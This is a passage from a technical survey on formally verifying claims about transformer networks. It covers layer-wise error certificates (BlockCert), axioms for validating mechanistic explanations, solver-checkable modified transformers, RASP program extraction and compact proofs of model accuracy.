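Measured amplification is usually much smaller than Lipschitz constants allow, but it can't replace those constants in a proof. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) proved the two-layer case of a similar bound in the proof assistant Lean 4. They then replaced each Lipschitz constant with the ratio of the hidden vector's length after a layer to its length before. The product of these ratios stayed below 530 for models of up to 7 billion parameters, but they caution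 that it is not a worst-case guarantee. A length ratio can be close to 1 even where a function greatly amplifies small changes to its input. For example, the output of $f(x) = x + \sin(1000x)$ at $x = 10$ is within 10% of its input, but the slope reaches 1,001 nearby.

### BlockCert

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) tried to certify real language models layer by layer. It builds a surrogate for each layer (or block), an explicit version that a small interpreter can run. In the experiments, the surrogates have the same architecture and weights as the original layers, so any difference comes only from numerical details of the two implementations. These surrogates are no easier to interpret than the network, but they are a useful test of the certification method.

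For each surrogate, BlockCert writes a certificate containing:

- the model, the layer and a description of the prompts;
- the largest and the average error over all tokens in those prompts;
- the share of tokens with an error of at most 0.01, and a similar measure of how much the surrogate changes the model's loss;
- cryptographic hashes of the stored weights and data, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the files;
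- whether the layer passed, which usually required at least 94% of tokens to be within 0.01.

Anyone with the files can re-check a certificate. A small program confirms that the hashes match, reruns the surrogate on the stored data, recalculates the errors, and confirms that the verdict follows from them.

On the first layer of GPT-2 small, with two prompts, the average error was about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. For TinyLlama, an open 1.1-billion-parameter model, the surrogates of all 22 layers reproduced between 94.5% and 100% of tokens to within 0.01. The three layers that Andric tried from Llama-3.2-3B also passed. Replacing every TinyLlama layer changed the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) on ten prompts by only 0.00006, from about 253.

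Even so, the hidden vectors of the stitched model differed from the original's by up to 2.13, while the largest local error among the five layers with published figures was 0.041. If the other layers have similar errors, the local errors of all 22 layers add up to roughly 0.4, so the network must have amplified them.

### Measured errors in a theorem about all inputs

Andric also used Lean 4 to prove the composition bound for any number of layers. The theorem assumes that each layer's error is at most $\varepsilon_i$ on every possible vector, and that both the layer and its surrogate have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_i$.

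Errors measured on a dataset don't meet the first assumption. The values of $\varepsilon_i$ for TinyLlama are the largest errors over ten prompts (251 tokens), and another prompt could produce a larger one. Re-checking the certificate repeats the test on the same data, so it confirms that these values are correct for those prompts but not that they hold for others. By contrast, when CompCert's checker accepts a register assignment, the result covers every input to the compiled program.

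The measured errors are valid for the ten prompts, but the theorem isn't needed there because running both models and comparing their outputs gives the exact difference instead of a loose bound. The theorem would be useful for prompts that nobody has run, but the measured errors provide no guarantee for those. Andric acknowledges this and describes the certificates as empirical summaries rather than proofs.

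The second assumption is only partly met. For five layers, Andric used a verifier to bound the Lipschitz constant of the MLP, but only within a distance of 1 from a chosen point. The bounds for attention are derived from the weights and can hold only if something else, such as a normalisation step, limits the size of the inputs. Combining the MLP and attention bounds gives constants between about 160,000 and 600,000 per layer. If the remaining layers have constants of at least 100,000, the first layer's error of 0.002 alone adds more than $10^{100}$ to the bound, while the largest difference observed was 2.13.

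In another of Andric's experiments, reducing the output of the MLP in layer 15 to a third changed that layer's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final hidden vector by up to 42.23, about ten times as much. This is again far below the factor of $10^{30}$ that six layers with constants of 100,000 each would allow.

Meeting the first assumption would require proving that each $\varepsilon_i$ holds over a region of vectors, for instance by bound propagation, and that both models' hidden vectors stay inside these regions. The proof would only have to bound rounding errors for surrogates with copied weights, but for a transcoder it would involve all the obstacles to verifying a single transcoder layer.

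### Comparing descriptions instead of vectors

Amplification is a problem because a hidden vector can be slightly wrong. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) avoids it by comparing discrete states, which either match or don't. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a method of analysing programs that tracks a simple description of each value instead of the value itself. For example, an analyser might record only whether each number is negative, zero or positive. It can still conclude that the product of two negative numbers is positive.

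Palumbo and colleagues treat an explanation of a network as a readable program with steps $h_1, \dots, h_n$, one for each component of the network. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's vectors after component $i$ into the program's terms, and $\gamma_i$ translates back. Let $s_i$ be the program's state after step $i$ when it runs on its own, so $s_0 = \alpha_0(x_0)$ and $s_i = h_i(s_{i-1})$. Let $R_i$ be the rest of the network after component $i$, so that $R_i(x_i)$ is the network's final answer. The explanation is valid with error rate $\varepsilon$ if each of these axioms holds, for every $i$, on at least a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of inputs:

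| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(x_i) = s_i$ |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(x_i) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(x_{i-1}))$ |
| Prefix replaceability | $R_i(\gamma_i(s_i)) = R_i(x_i)$ |
| Component replaceability | $R_i(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(x_{i-1})))) = R_i(x_i)$ |

The equivalence axioms compare internal states, while the replaceability axioms compare final answers after part of the network has been swapped for the program. In the component axioms, each step of the program starts from the network's own state, while in the prefix axioms the program runs from the beginning, so earlier mistakes carry forward. Palumbo and colleagues propose two more axioms for future work, which require that a compiler could turn the program back into a network with the same architecture, or even the same weights.

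If component equivalence held on every input, prefix equivalence would follow by induction, as in a simulation proof. If each component can instead fail on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, those inputs may differ between components, so the first $i$ components can fail on a share of up to $i\varepsilon$. This bound grows linearly with depth and involves no Lipschitz constants, but it becomes useless once $i$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$, which is 100 components at a 1% error rate. Component replaceability does not give even this bound without strong extra assumptions, such as every component of the network being invertible.

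### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$", each with two conditions of which at least one must hold. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and it reached 99.76% accuracy. Their explanation has three steps:

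1. The first layer turns the tokens into a list of clauses.
2. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula against particular assignments, of which there are 32.
3. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

They estimated the error rates on test formulas. The table gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for each:

| Axiom | Clauses | Neurons | Answer |
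|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The 0.004% figure corresponds to no mismatches in 80,000 formulas. The weakest part is the description of the neurons, which is wrong about at least one of the 34 neurons on up to 18% of formulas. These errors rarely change the answer because several neurons respond to the same formula.

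The neuron rules in the table are small decision trees. Palumbo and colleagues also tried simpler rules, under which a neuron is active if any assignment on a short list satisfies the formula. These described the neurons much less accurately than the trees did (30.9% error) but matched the network's final answer better (0.29% error). Someone who checked only the outputs would therefore have chosen the less accurate account of the mechanism.

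The lists in the simpler rules cover all 32 assignments, so the explanation solves every 2-SAT formula correctly. The network is wrong about 0.24% of the time, so nearly all of the disagreement is probably the network's own mistakes. This likely explains why the two match so closely, but the explanation can't help anyone predict when the network will fail.

The results also depend on the translation functions. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as active if its value is above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when they translate back into the network with $\gamma$. Without this higher value, replacing the network up to these neurons with the decision-tree rules changed as many as 25% of the answers. Some of the explanation's success is therefore due to $\gamma$, and anyone who publishes error rates should also publish the translation functions.

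Palumbo and colleagues tested all four axioms but proved none of them. They also made worst-case calculations about attention in the first layer, which cover every possible formula. For example, the final token gives every token between 2.09% and 2.85% of its attention, close to the 2.44% of a uniform average. These calculations support the explanation of the first layer, but they don't establish any of the axioms. The researchers used the solver Z3 to label the formulas and to check whether the neuron rules classify every formula correctly, but they don't report the result of that check. Even if it succeeded, it would be a proof about the explanation, not the network.

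The axioms were also applied to an existing explanation of a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, and no mismatches appeared in the tests. That network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so running all of them would have given an exact result instead of an estimate.

### Locating faults and reusing checks

The main advantage of checking each layer is that it shows where in the network a failure occurs. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing each clause from the first step of their explanation with a random one 1% of the time. Since a formula has ten clauses, this corrupted nearly 10% of formulas. The component equivalence error rose from 0.004% to 9.4% for the first step and stayed the same for the other two, which identifies the first step as the faulty one. The prefix equivalence error rose for every step, which shows how far the fault spread. For the final answer,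 it rose only from 1.3% to 3.2%, because many corrupted clauses don't change whether a formula is satisfiable.

Adding up the three components' error rates guarantees only that at most 28% of answers are wrong, about nine times the measured rate of 3.2%. Comparing outputs alone would have given the measured rate but not the cause of the errors, so both kinds of check are worth running.

Layer-wise checks also save work when one layer's replacement changes. If a researcher retrains the transcoder for one layer, only that layer's $\varepsilon_i$ needs a new proof, as long as the other layers' proofs cover the vectors that the new transcoder produces. Simple arithmetic then gives the new bound for the whole model. BlockCert supports this reuse, since its certificate for a full model lists the hashes of the certificates for individual layers. Tests of the prefix axioms are less reusable, because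 changing one component means repeating them for every later one.

A bound on the whole model is vacuous if it is larger than the differences that matter. For example, to guarantee the same top choice, the bound on the scores must be less than half of the network's margin. The bounds for TinyLlama exceed this limit by about 100 orders of magnitude. Current transcoders would have trouble meeting it even if no layer amplified errors. The cross-layer transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained left 27% of the variance unexplained, so its typical error is about half as large ($\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$) as the typical variation in the output it imitates. The worst-case sum of such errors over 36 layers is far too large to be useful.

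## Replacing parts of a network with programs a solver can check

All the checks described so far leave the network unchanged, and an ordinary transformer is hard to reason about at any useful scale. Another option is to alter the network until a solver can handle it. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this with two transformers, one with about 8,000 parameters and one the size of GPT-2, and proved claims about small circuits inside the altered networks. The work is a single-author preprint, but its code and per-input records are public.

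### Swapping out the hard components

SMT solvers work best on linear arithmetic, which consists of sums, multiplication by known constants, comparisons and case distinctions. Several parts of a transformer fall outside it:

| Component | Why it is hard for a solver | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights | Takes exponentials of unknowns | Sparsemax |
| GELU, the nonlinear function in the MLPs | A smooth curve based on the normal distribution | LeakyReLU, which has two straight pieces |
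| Layer normalisation | Divides by a standard deviation that depends on the input | Scaling by a fixed number |
| Attention itself | Multiplies vectors that both depend on the input | Short programs in a few chosen heads |

Sparsemax returns the list of weights closest to the scores, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. For the scores 1, 0.6 and −0.5, softmax gives weights of about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. Sparsemax subtracts 0.3 from each score and sets the negative result to zero, which gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Once a solver has fixed which weights are above zero, the weights are linear functions of the scores.

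At GPT-2 scale, sparsemax raised the average loss on web text by 0.063, from 3.134, and LeakyReLU did not measurably raise it. Normalisation was harder to replace. Somani first tried BandNorm, a substitute made of linear pieces, which on its own raised the loss by 0.184. Removing normalisation after training worked better. Over 5,000 steps of further training, a fixed number gradually replaced the standard deviation in each of the 25 normalisation layers, which raised the loss by only 0.009. The resulting model's perplexity was about 7% higher than that of an ordinary model trained in the same way.

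### Attention heads as short programs

Even with sparsemax, an attention head multiplies unknowns by unknowns. Somani avoids this by replacing the part of the head that computes attention weights with a rule about tokens and positions, such as "attend to the first quotation mark in the prompt". For any prompt, the rule yields fixed attention weights, so the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads. The head keeps the matrices that determine what it copies from the positions it attends to.

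A search accepts a rule only if it leads to the required decision on every prompt in a stated list. The rule does not have to reproduce the original attention pattern. In the small model, the positions chosen by the accepted rules overlapped with those of the original heads by 69% to 88%.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) use a looser standard on a larger scale in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They had a language model write Python programs that imitate attention patterns in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. A set of fewer than 1,000 programs reached a median overlap of up to 70% with the original patterns. In the best case, replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by 16% on average. These figures are averages over sampled text, like the usual measures for transcoders.

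### The four properties

Somani checks a circuit on a finite list of prompts $D$, and compares only the scores of a few candidate tokens. For the task of closing a quotation, the candidates are the single and the double quotation mark, and the circuit's decision is whichever scores higher. The network could score some other word above both without affecting the claim. The properties are:

1. Equivalence: on every prompt in $D$, the circuit makes the same decision as a short reference program.
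2. Invariance: the decision stays the same when only irrelevant parts of the prompt change.
3. Edge necessity: for each connection (edge) in the circuit, there is a prompt on which setting that connection's contribution to zero changes the decision.
4. Robustness: the decision stays the same if each entry of the circuit's final vector changes by up to $\varepsilon$.

Robustness is a region proof, but an easy one, because the region comes after all the nonlinear steps. The score of token $t$ is $u_t \cdot r + b_t$, where $r$ is the final vector and $u_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed weights. Suppose the circuit prefers token $y$ to token $t$ by a margin $m$. Changing each entry of $r$ by at most $\varepsilon$ can reduce the margin by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute differences between $u_y$ and $u_t$. The decision therefore holds throughout the region exactly when

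$$m > \varepsilon\, \lVert u_y - u_t \rVert_1.$$

### A small model, and training that bypassed the programs

The small model has a vocabulary of 32 tokens and two tasks, closing quotations and closing brackets, each with 128 possible inputs. Its quote circuit has three edges, and its bracket circuit has six. Somani verified all four properties for both circuits, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

That success partly depended on the training run. After retraining with the same design, the verifier returned "unknown" on robustness for both tasks, even at a tenth of the radius. For half of the inputs, the region crossed a boundary between BandNorm's linear pieces, and the verifier could handle only one piece at a time. A version without normalisation passed.

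The next step was to install programs in the attention heads and retrain the model to work with them. Plain retraining restored the right answers almost perfectly, with a KL divergence of 0.0000074 in one run. But the rest of the network had learned to do the task without the programs, so removing them made no difference.

Somani then changed the training so that each replaced head had to matter, and the computation moved to a later head. A third version switched off the programs, individually and together, during training, and also replaced that later head with a program. The resulting circuits had no ordinary attention heads left and passed all four checks.

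### Circuits in the GPT-2-size model

At the larger scale, Somani first looked for circuits in the ordinary way, by deleting connections from the network after normalisation had been removed. Each round chose a circuit on one set of prompts and tested it once on new ones, which then joined the set for the next round:

| Prompts used to choose the circuit | New prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
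|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In the last round, the quote circuit had 17 edges and failed on one prompt. The bracket circuit was correct on all 512 prompts, but only because it had grown to 340 edges and kept all 144 of the network's attention heads, so it explained nothing about how the network does the task.

Both tasks require finding the opening mark and choosing the closing mark of the same type, so the bracket task isn't harder in principle. But the network seems to use many more components for it, so success on one behaviour is weak evidence that the next will be feasible. Somani plans to build a bracket circuit from programs at this scale but reports no result.

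### Preventing new bypasses

For quotations, Somani stopped looking for a circuit that would work on new prompts and limited the domain to the 1,280 prompts from the last round, half for each type of quotation mark. Somani replaced the two attention heads in the quote circuit with programs and allowed the whole network to be retrained. After several attempts, the network made the right decision on every prompt, but it also did so with both programs switched off.

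Most of this bypass existed before retraining. In the network before any program was installed, switching off the same two heads had left 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions correct. Retraining only extended the bypass to the other 24 prompts.

Somani then froze every weight outside the program heads and trained only the matrices inside them. Let $M_\theta$ be the network with program-head weights $\theta$, let $\theta_0$ be those weights before training, and let $\text{off}(M_\theta)$ be the network with the outputs of those heads set to zero. The weights $\theta$ affect the rest of the network only through these outputs, so for any $\theta$

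$$\text{off}(M_\theta) = \text{off}(M_{\theta_0}).$$

Training can't teach the network to work without the programs because the frozen weights don't change, which anyone can confirm by checking their hashes. After training, the network was correct on all 1,280 prompts with the programs on and on 1,256 with them off, because the design prevents new bypasses but doesn't remove the one the network already had.

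The altered network's perplexity rose from 24.7 to 25.6, a noticeable increase for changing two heads out of 144. This is probably because the original heads also did work that rules for quotation marks cannot do.

A final search for the smallest circuit removed one of the two program heads. The three remaining edges run from the embedding to the first MLP, from that MLP to the program head in layer 7, and from that head to the scores. The MLP was not replaced with a program, so the program head shows where the head attends but not how the MLP computes the features the head uses.

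To check a prompt, the verifier applies the program's rule and uses exact fractions to work out which linear piece of each LeakyReLU applies. The circuit then reduces to one exact number per candidate token. All four properties held on all 1,280 prompts, and the check took 67 seconds. With an earlier encoding that kept the intermediate values as unknowns, building the formula for one prompt took about 494 seconds. At that rate, all 1,280 would take about a week.

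### What running 1,280 prompts already proves

On a list this short, three of the four properties can be checked without a solver. Running the circuit on every prompt shows whether it matches the reference program, and comparing the results for related prompts shows whether it is invariant. Running it again with each edge removed in turn shows whether that edge is ever needed. Somani acknowledges that enumeration is enough to compare decisions on the listed prompts, but counts the search for necessary edges among the solver's contributions, even though enumeration is also enough for that search on a fixed list.

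The robustness result goes beyond enumeration because it covers infinitely many final vectors for each prompt. The smallest radius was 0.0151 and the median was 0.0226. But the result follows from the margin formula, and the solver spent no measurable time searching. By this point the circuit is so simple that the solver only does exact arithmetic on fractions.

The proof uses exact fractions, but the model runs on floating-point hardware, so the proof does not strictly cover the running model. The largest difference between the verifier's scores and the running model's was about $10^{-8}$, which is very unlikely to change any of these decisions.

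A solver is more useful when the domain has too many inputs to list. Somani kept one counterexample to the quote circuit, a very short synthetic input outside the 1,280 prompts.

### The altered model and the original

The GPT-2-size result involves several models, and the proof applies to only one. Somani began with a newly trained model that already used sparsemax and LeakyReLU, removed its normalisation, and then installed and trained the program heads. The proof covers three connections in the last version, with the rest of the network deleted. The complete altered network made the same decisions when run on the 1,280 prompts. No proof connects these results to the earlier versions or to an ordinary GPT-2, and Somani does not claim that the original heads carried out the program.

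The old bypass weakens the explanation even for the altered network. Switching off the program in the isolated circuit leaves 640 of the 1,280 decisions correct, which is chance level, but switching off both programs in the complete network leaves 1,256 correct. A person who studied the circuit would therefore wrongly predict the effect of intervening on the network, although the circuit and the network make the same decisions on every listed prompt.

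The robustness result would extend the proof to the complete network if the deleted components changed each entry of the final vector by less than the certified radius. That is very unlikely, because the typical spread of those entries near the output was about 0.3, about 20 times the smallest radius.

Verifying a modified copy makes most sense when the copy is the model that people will use. Developers could then accept some loss of quality in exchange for a part whose behaviour they can verify, much as CompCert's users accept slightly slower programs. For someone who wants to understand an existing network, the copy is another replacement model, and it is still unknown how well it agrees with the original.

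Somani also describes a method that leaves the original circuit unchanged. A small ReLU network learns to imitate the circuit on a bounded set of inputs, and a solver compares a proposed program with this network. In one test, a program for tracking quotations matched every example used to fit it, but the solver found an input on which the circuit chose a single quotation mark and the program chose a double one. The input was a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved that the program and the ReLU network agreed throughout the bounded domain. This proof applies to the circuit only if the network also matches the circuit on every input in that domain.

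### Programs recovered from trained transformers

Other researchers try to extract a program from an unmodified network. They usually express it in a version of RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. A RASP program selects positions in a text, combines information from them, and transforms the result at each position.

Program extraction is easiest to judge when the original program is known. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to reverse a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the original program.

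Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) studied normally trained transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They proved that if every layer normalisation is linear, a GPT-2-style transformer has a program in their version of RASP that gives exactly the same outputs. The program has a separate variable for each path that information can take through the attention heads, so its length grows exponentially with depth. For a model with four layers of four heads, it has 16,201,616 lines.

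They then remove every part that has little effect on the output. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, this left a three-line program. The program averages over the characters so far to get the share of each. It then uses the shares as scores and turns the scores into probabilities. On the string "abaca", the shares of "a", "b" and "c" are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so its answer is "a".

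The exact program is too long to read, and the short one has only been tested. Huang and colleagues accept a short program if its predictions match the network's on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens. They use the same test to judge another approximation, which replaces the normalisation with a linear step.

The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. For algorithmic tasks such as sorting and copying, the method recovered programs from the networks that also worked on longer inputs, but from none of the others. For formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, it succeeded with nine of the 14 networks that handled longer inputs and none of the three that did not. Six networks were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones, and three of these yielded no program even when it had to match the network only on short inputs. The method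 therefore seems to work mainly on networks that have learned a clean rule, but safety researchers often care most about the ones that haven't.

### Proving that two programs agree

A solver can do much more with a program than with a network. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, check programs in C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting. To compare two programs, they translate both into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, and run a model checker that uses SMT solvers to search for an input that only one program accepts.

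A correct C-RASP program for recognizing balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts a string if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. A program that checked only the totals would wrongly accept "][", and the checker could return that string as a counterexample.

These proofs cover strings of every length, unlike the proofs about neural circuits. As with compiler validators, no method settles every case, and the tool sometimes runs out of time. Jiang and colleagues used the tool to find shorter programs equivalent to a given one, with each counterexample guiding the next attempt. They succeeded for 15 of 18 languages within five minutes each. They also learned a program for balanced brackets from labelled examples alone, which classified 99.5% of new strings correctly but did not match the language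 exactly.

No trained network takes part in these proofs. The programs come from a search over labelled examples or from a given program, so nothing connects them to what a particular transformer computes. The table compares how each group checks its programs:

| Work | Program compared with | Check | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Attention in unmodified language models | Overlap of patterns, perplexity | Sampled text |
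| Huang and colleagues | Small unmodified transformers | At least 90% matching predictions | Random samples of up to 150 tokens |
| Somani | A circuit in an altered GPT-2-size model | Exact arithmetic | 1,280 listed prompts |
| Jiang and colleagues | Another program | Model checker | Strings of every length |

It may be possible to apply the last kind of check to a real network. Huang and colleagues prove that their version of RASP defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP, provided that the programs round their values, ignore absolute positions and use only certain constants. One could therefore try translating a network's exact program and its short version into C-RASP, then using a model checker to test whether they agree. Any proof of agreement would still depend on the linear normalisation. Size is the larger obstacle, because the translation needs a separate condition for every value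 that each variable can take, and the exact program can already have millions of lines. For now this looks realistic only for very small transformers, perhaps with a single layer.

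## Proving a bound on accuracy from an explanation of the network

Proving that a readable program matches a trained network is feasible only at very small scales, so some researchers instead prove a weaker result, that the network gives the right answer on at least a stated share of inputs. Running the network on every input would prove this but is usually far too slow. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof by showing which inputs can be handled together. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach.

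### A computation and an argument

Each of their proofs has two parts. One is a computation $C$, which takes the network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number is never too high, whatever the weights are:

$$C(M) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\text{score}(M, x)\big] \quad \text{for every network } M \text{ of the given design.}$$

Here $D$ is a distribution over inputs. If the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right-hand side is the network's accuracy. A researcher makes the argument once and then runs $C$ on each trained network, much as CompCert's developers proved a checker correct once and the compiler then runs it on every compilation.

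A valid $C$ can still be useless, such as one that always returns 0. A computation that runs the network on every input returns the exact accuracy but takes the longest. The argument that $C$ is valid is short compared with the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the running time of $C$. They look for proofs that are much shorter than brute force and still give a high bound.

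The explanation determines which parts of the network $C$ calculates, in a simplified form. $C$ sets everything else to whatever values would hurt accuracy most. Because these are worst-case values, rather than the zeros or averages used in an ordinary circuit test, a wrong explanation can lower the bound but can't make it false.

### Picking the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each network had one attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

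The networks all work in roughly the same way. The head gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. If the list contains 50 and 49, the head attends to 50 about 3.4 times as much as to 49, so the network usually outputs 50.

From this explanation, Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies: brute force, one whose cost grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, and 100 cheaper variants. The table gives the average bound over the 151 networks for some of them:

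| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick described below | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |

Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds and depended on more of the explanation. Gross and colleagues estimated that the brute-force proof leaves about $2^{30}$ free numbers unexplained and the cubic proof about $2^{14}$.

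### Why the cubic proof needs far fewer cases

There are $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. The cubic proof checks only lists that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The last number is treated separately because the network gives its answer at that position.

Suppose the largest number is $m$ and some wrong answer is $c$. The last number $q$ fixes an attention score $s(t)$ for each number $t$ in the list. Let $\Delta(t)$ be how much copying from $t$ favours $m$ over $c$, and let $D$ be the effect of the last number that bypasses the attention head. Leaving aside the small effect of each number's position, the network prefers $m$ to $c$ when

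$$\frac{\sum_t e^{s(t)}\,\Delta(t)}{\sum_t e^{s(t)}} + D > 0,$$

where the sums run over the four numbers in the list. Multiplying by the denominator, which is always positive, gives

$$\sum_t w(t) > 0, \qquad w(t) = e^{s(t)}\big(\Delta(t) + D\big).$$

Each number now contributes its own term, and the term does not depend on the other numbers in the list apart from $q$. The terms for three lists with the same largest and last numbers are:

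| List | Sum |
|---|---|
| 7, 50, 31, 20 | $w(7) + w(50) + w(31) + w(20)$ |
| 7, 50, 7, 20 | $2w(7) + w(50) + w(20)$ |
| 31, 50, 31, 20 | $2w(31) + w(50) + w(20)$ |

The sum in the first row is the average of the sums in the other two, so if the network scores 50 above $c$ on both simpler lists, it must also do so on the mixed list. This holds for every wrong answer $c$, so we don't need to run the network on the mixed list.

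There are about 87,000 combinations of a largest number, a last number and a smaller third number, each with a few possible counts of copies. Position has some effect, so the proof assumes the worst order for each combination. It also calculates the network's few component matrices once, then looks up their entries, so each case takes much less computation than running the network.

The proof's saving over brute force grows with the length of the list because the number of combinations it checks hardly changes. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, far too many to run. The cubic proof covers the same inputs and took under two minutes. It proved an average accuracy of at least 88.4%, while sampling gave an estimate of about 99.5%.

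### What the cheaper proofs give up

The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers. The head gives little attention to numbers well below the largest, so the proofs can treat them as one group and assume that copying from them does the most harm possible. Similarly, the proofs use the worst bypass effect any last number could have, instead of checking the last number's effect against every possible largest number.

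Adding the worst cases of separate parts can give a very loose bound. Suppose one part of a score is $y$ and another is $-y$, where $y$ is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but the lowest values of the two parts are 0 and −10, which add up to −10. No single $y$ produces both. The averaging trick moves the predictable part of the second term into the first before taking the worst cases, which preserves most of the cancellation. It raised the proved accuracy bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

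Bounds were also tighter where the explanation fitted better. The explanation treats attention scores as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Networks that came closer to this pattern tended to get higher bounds from proofs of the same length. The correlation was moderate ($R^2 = 0.41$) for the type of proof that showed it most clearly.

### Small errors that a proof has to add up

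The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues found that replacing the product with its main pattern left only a small error. To reduce the computation, they then tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but they had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

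Layer-by-layer Lipschitz bounds are loose because they have to allow for all the errors adding up in the same direction. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their total is typically around 1, but the worst-case total is 100.

Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. The errors cancel because nothing lines them up, and it is hard to base a proof on the absence of a pattern. If they are right, better interpretability tools alone won't solve the problem, since even a complete account of the network's main algorithm would leave the noise unexplained.

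### Modular addition and group operations

Two follow-up papers, both co-written by Gross, apply the method to networks with nonlinear neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how its 512 neurons compute one from the other.

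Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron has an angle $\phi_i$, and its output acts like the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. With enough neurons, the sum comes close to

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi)\big]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is one of a few frequencies. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ equals $a + b$ modulo 59, so the network gives the correct answer the highest score.

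This means the MLP takes little compute to check. The slope of the curve is at most 2 for every $a$, $b$ and $c$, so the error of each rectangle can be bounded using only its width and how far its edges are from the neuron's angle. One pass over the neurons therefore bounds the error for all inputs and all answers.

For the network studied in most detail, the proved bounds were between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the true errors were between 3% and 5%. The bounds are loose because the errors from neighbouring rectangles that are too wide and too narrow partly cancel out, and Yip and colleagues have no efficient way to calculate by how much. They also bound only the main part of the MLP's output, so they don't prove that the network adds correctly. There are only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so running the network on all of them would show whether it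 does.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain accuracy bounds. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two permutations of five objects into a third. There are 120 such permutations and 14,400 pairs. Their proof works as follows:

1. From the explanation and the weights, build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
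2. Find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer. Its structure is so symmetrical that the margin is the same for every pair, so one run is enough.
3. For each pair, bound how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than that distance. The real network must be right on all of them.

This took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The average bound was 50.4%, with about half the networks getting a bound near 100% and the rest getting 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the explanation, for example by leaving out some of the neurons it requires. On the 55% of networks without such departures, the average bound was 91.7%.

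They also built a proof from an earlier explanation, which describes each neuron by the groups of permutations it treats alike, but the resulting accuracy bound was 0% for every network. Two teams had published contradictory accounts of the same type of network, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to show why the field needs a way to choose between explanations. They consider compact proofs a promising way to make that choice. Jaburi worked on both papers, so this endorsement is not independent.

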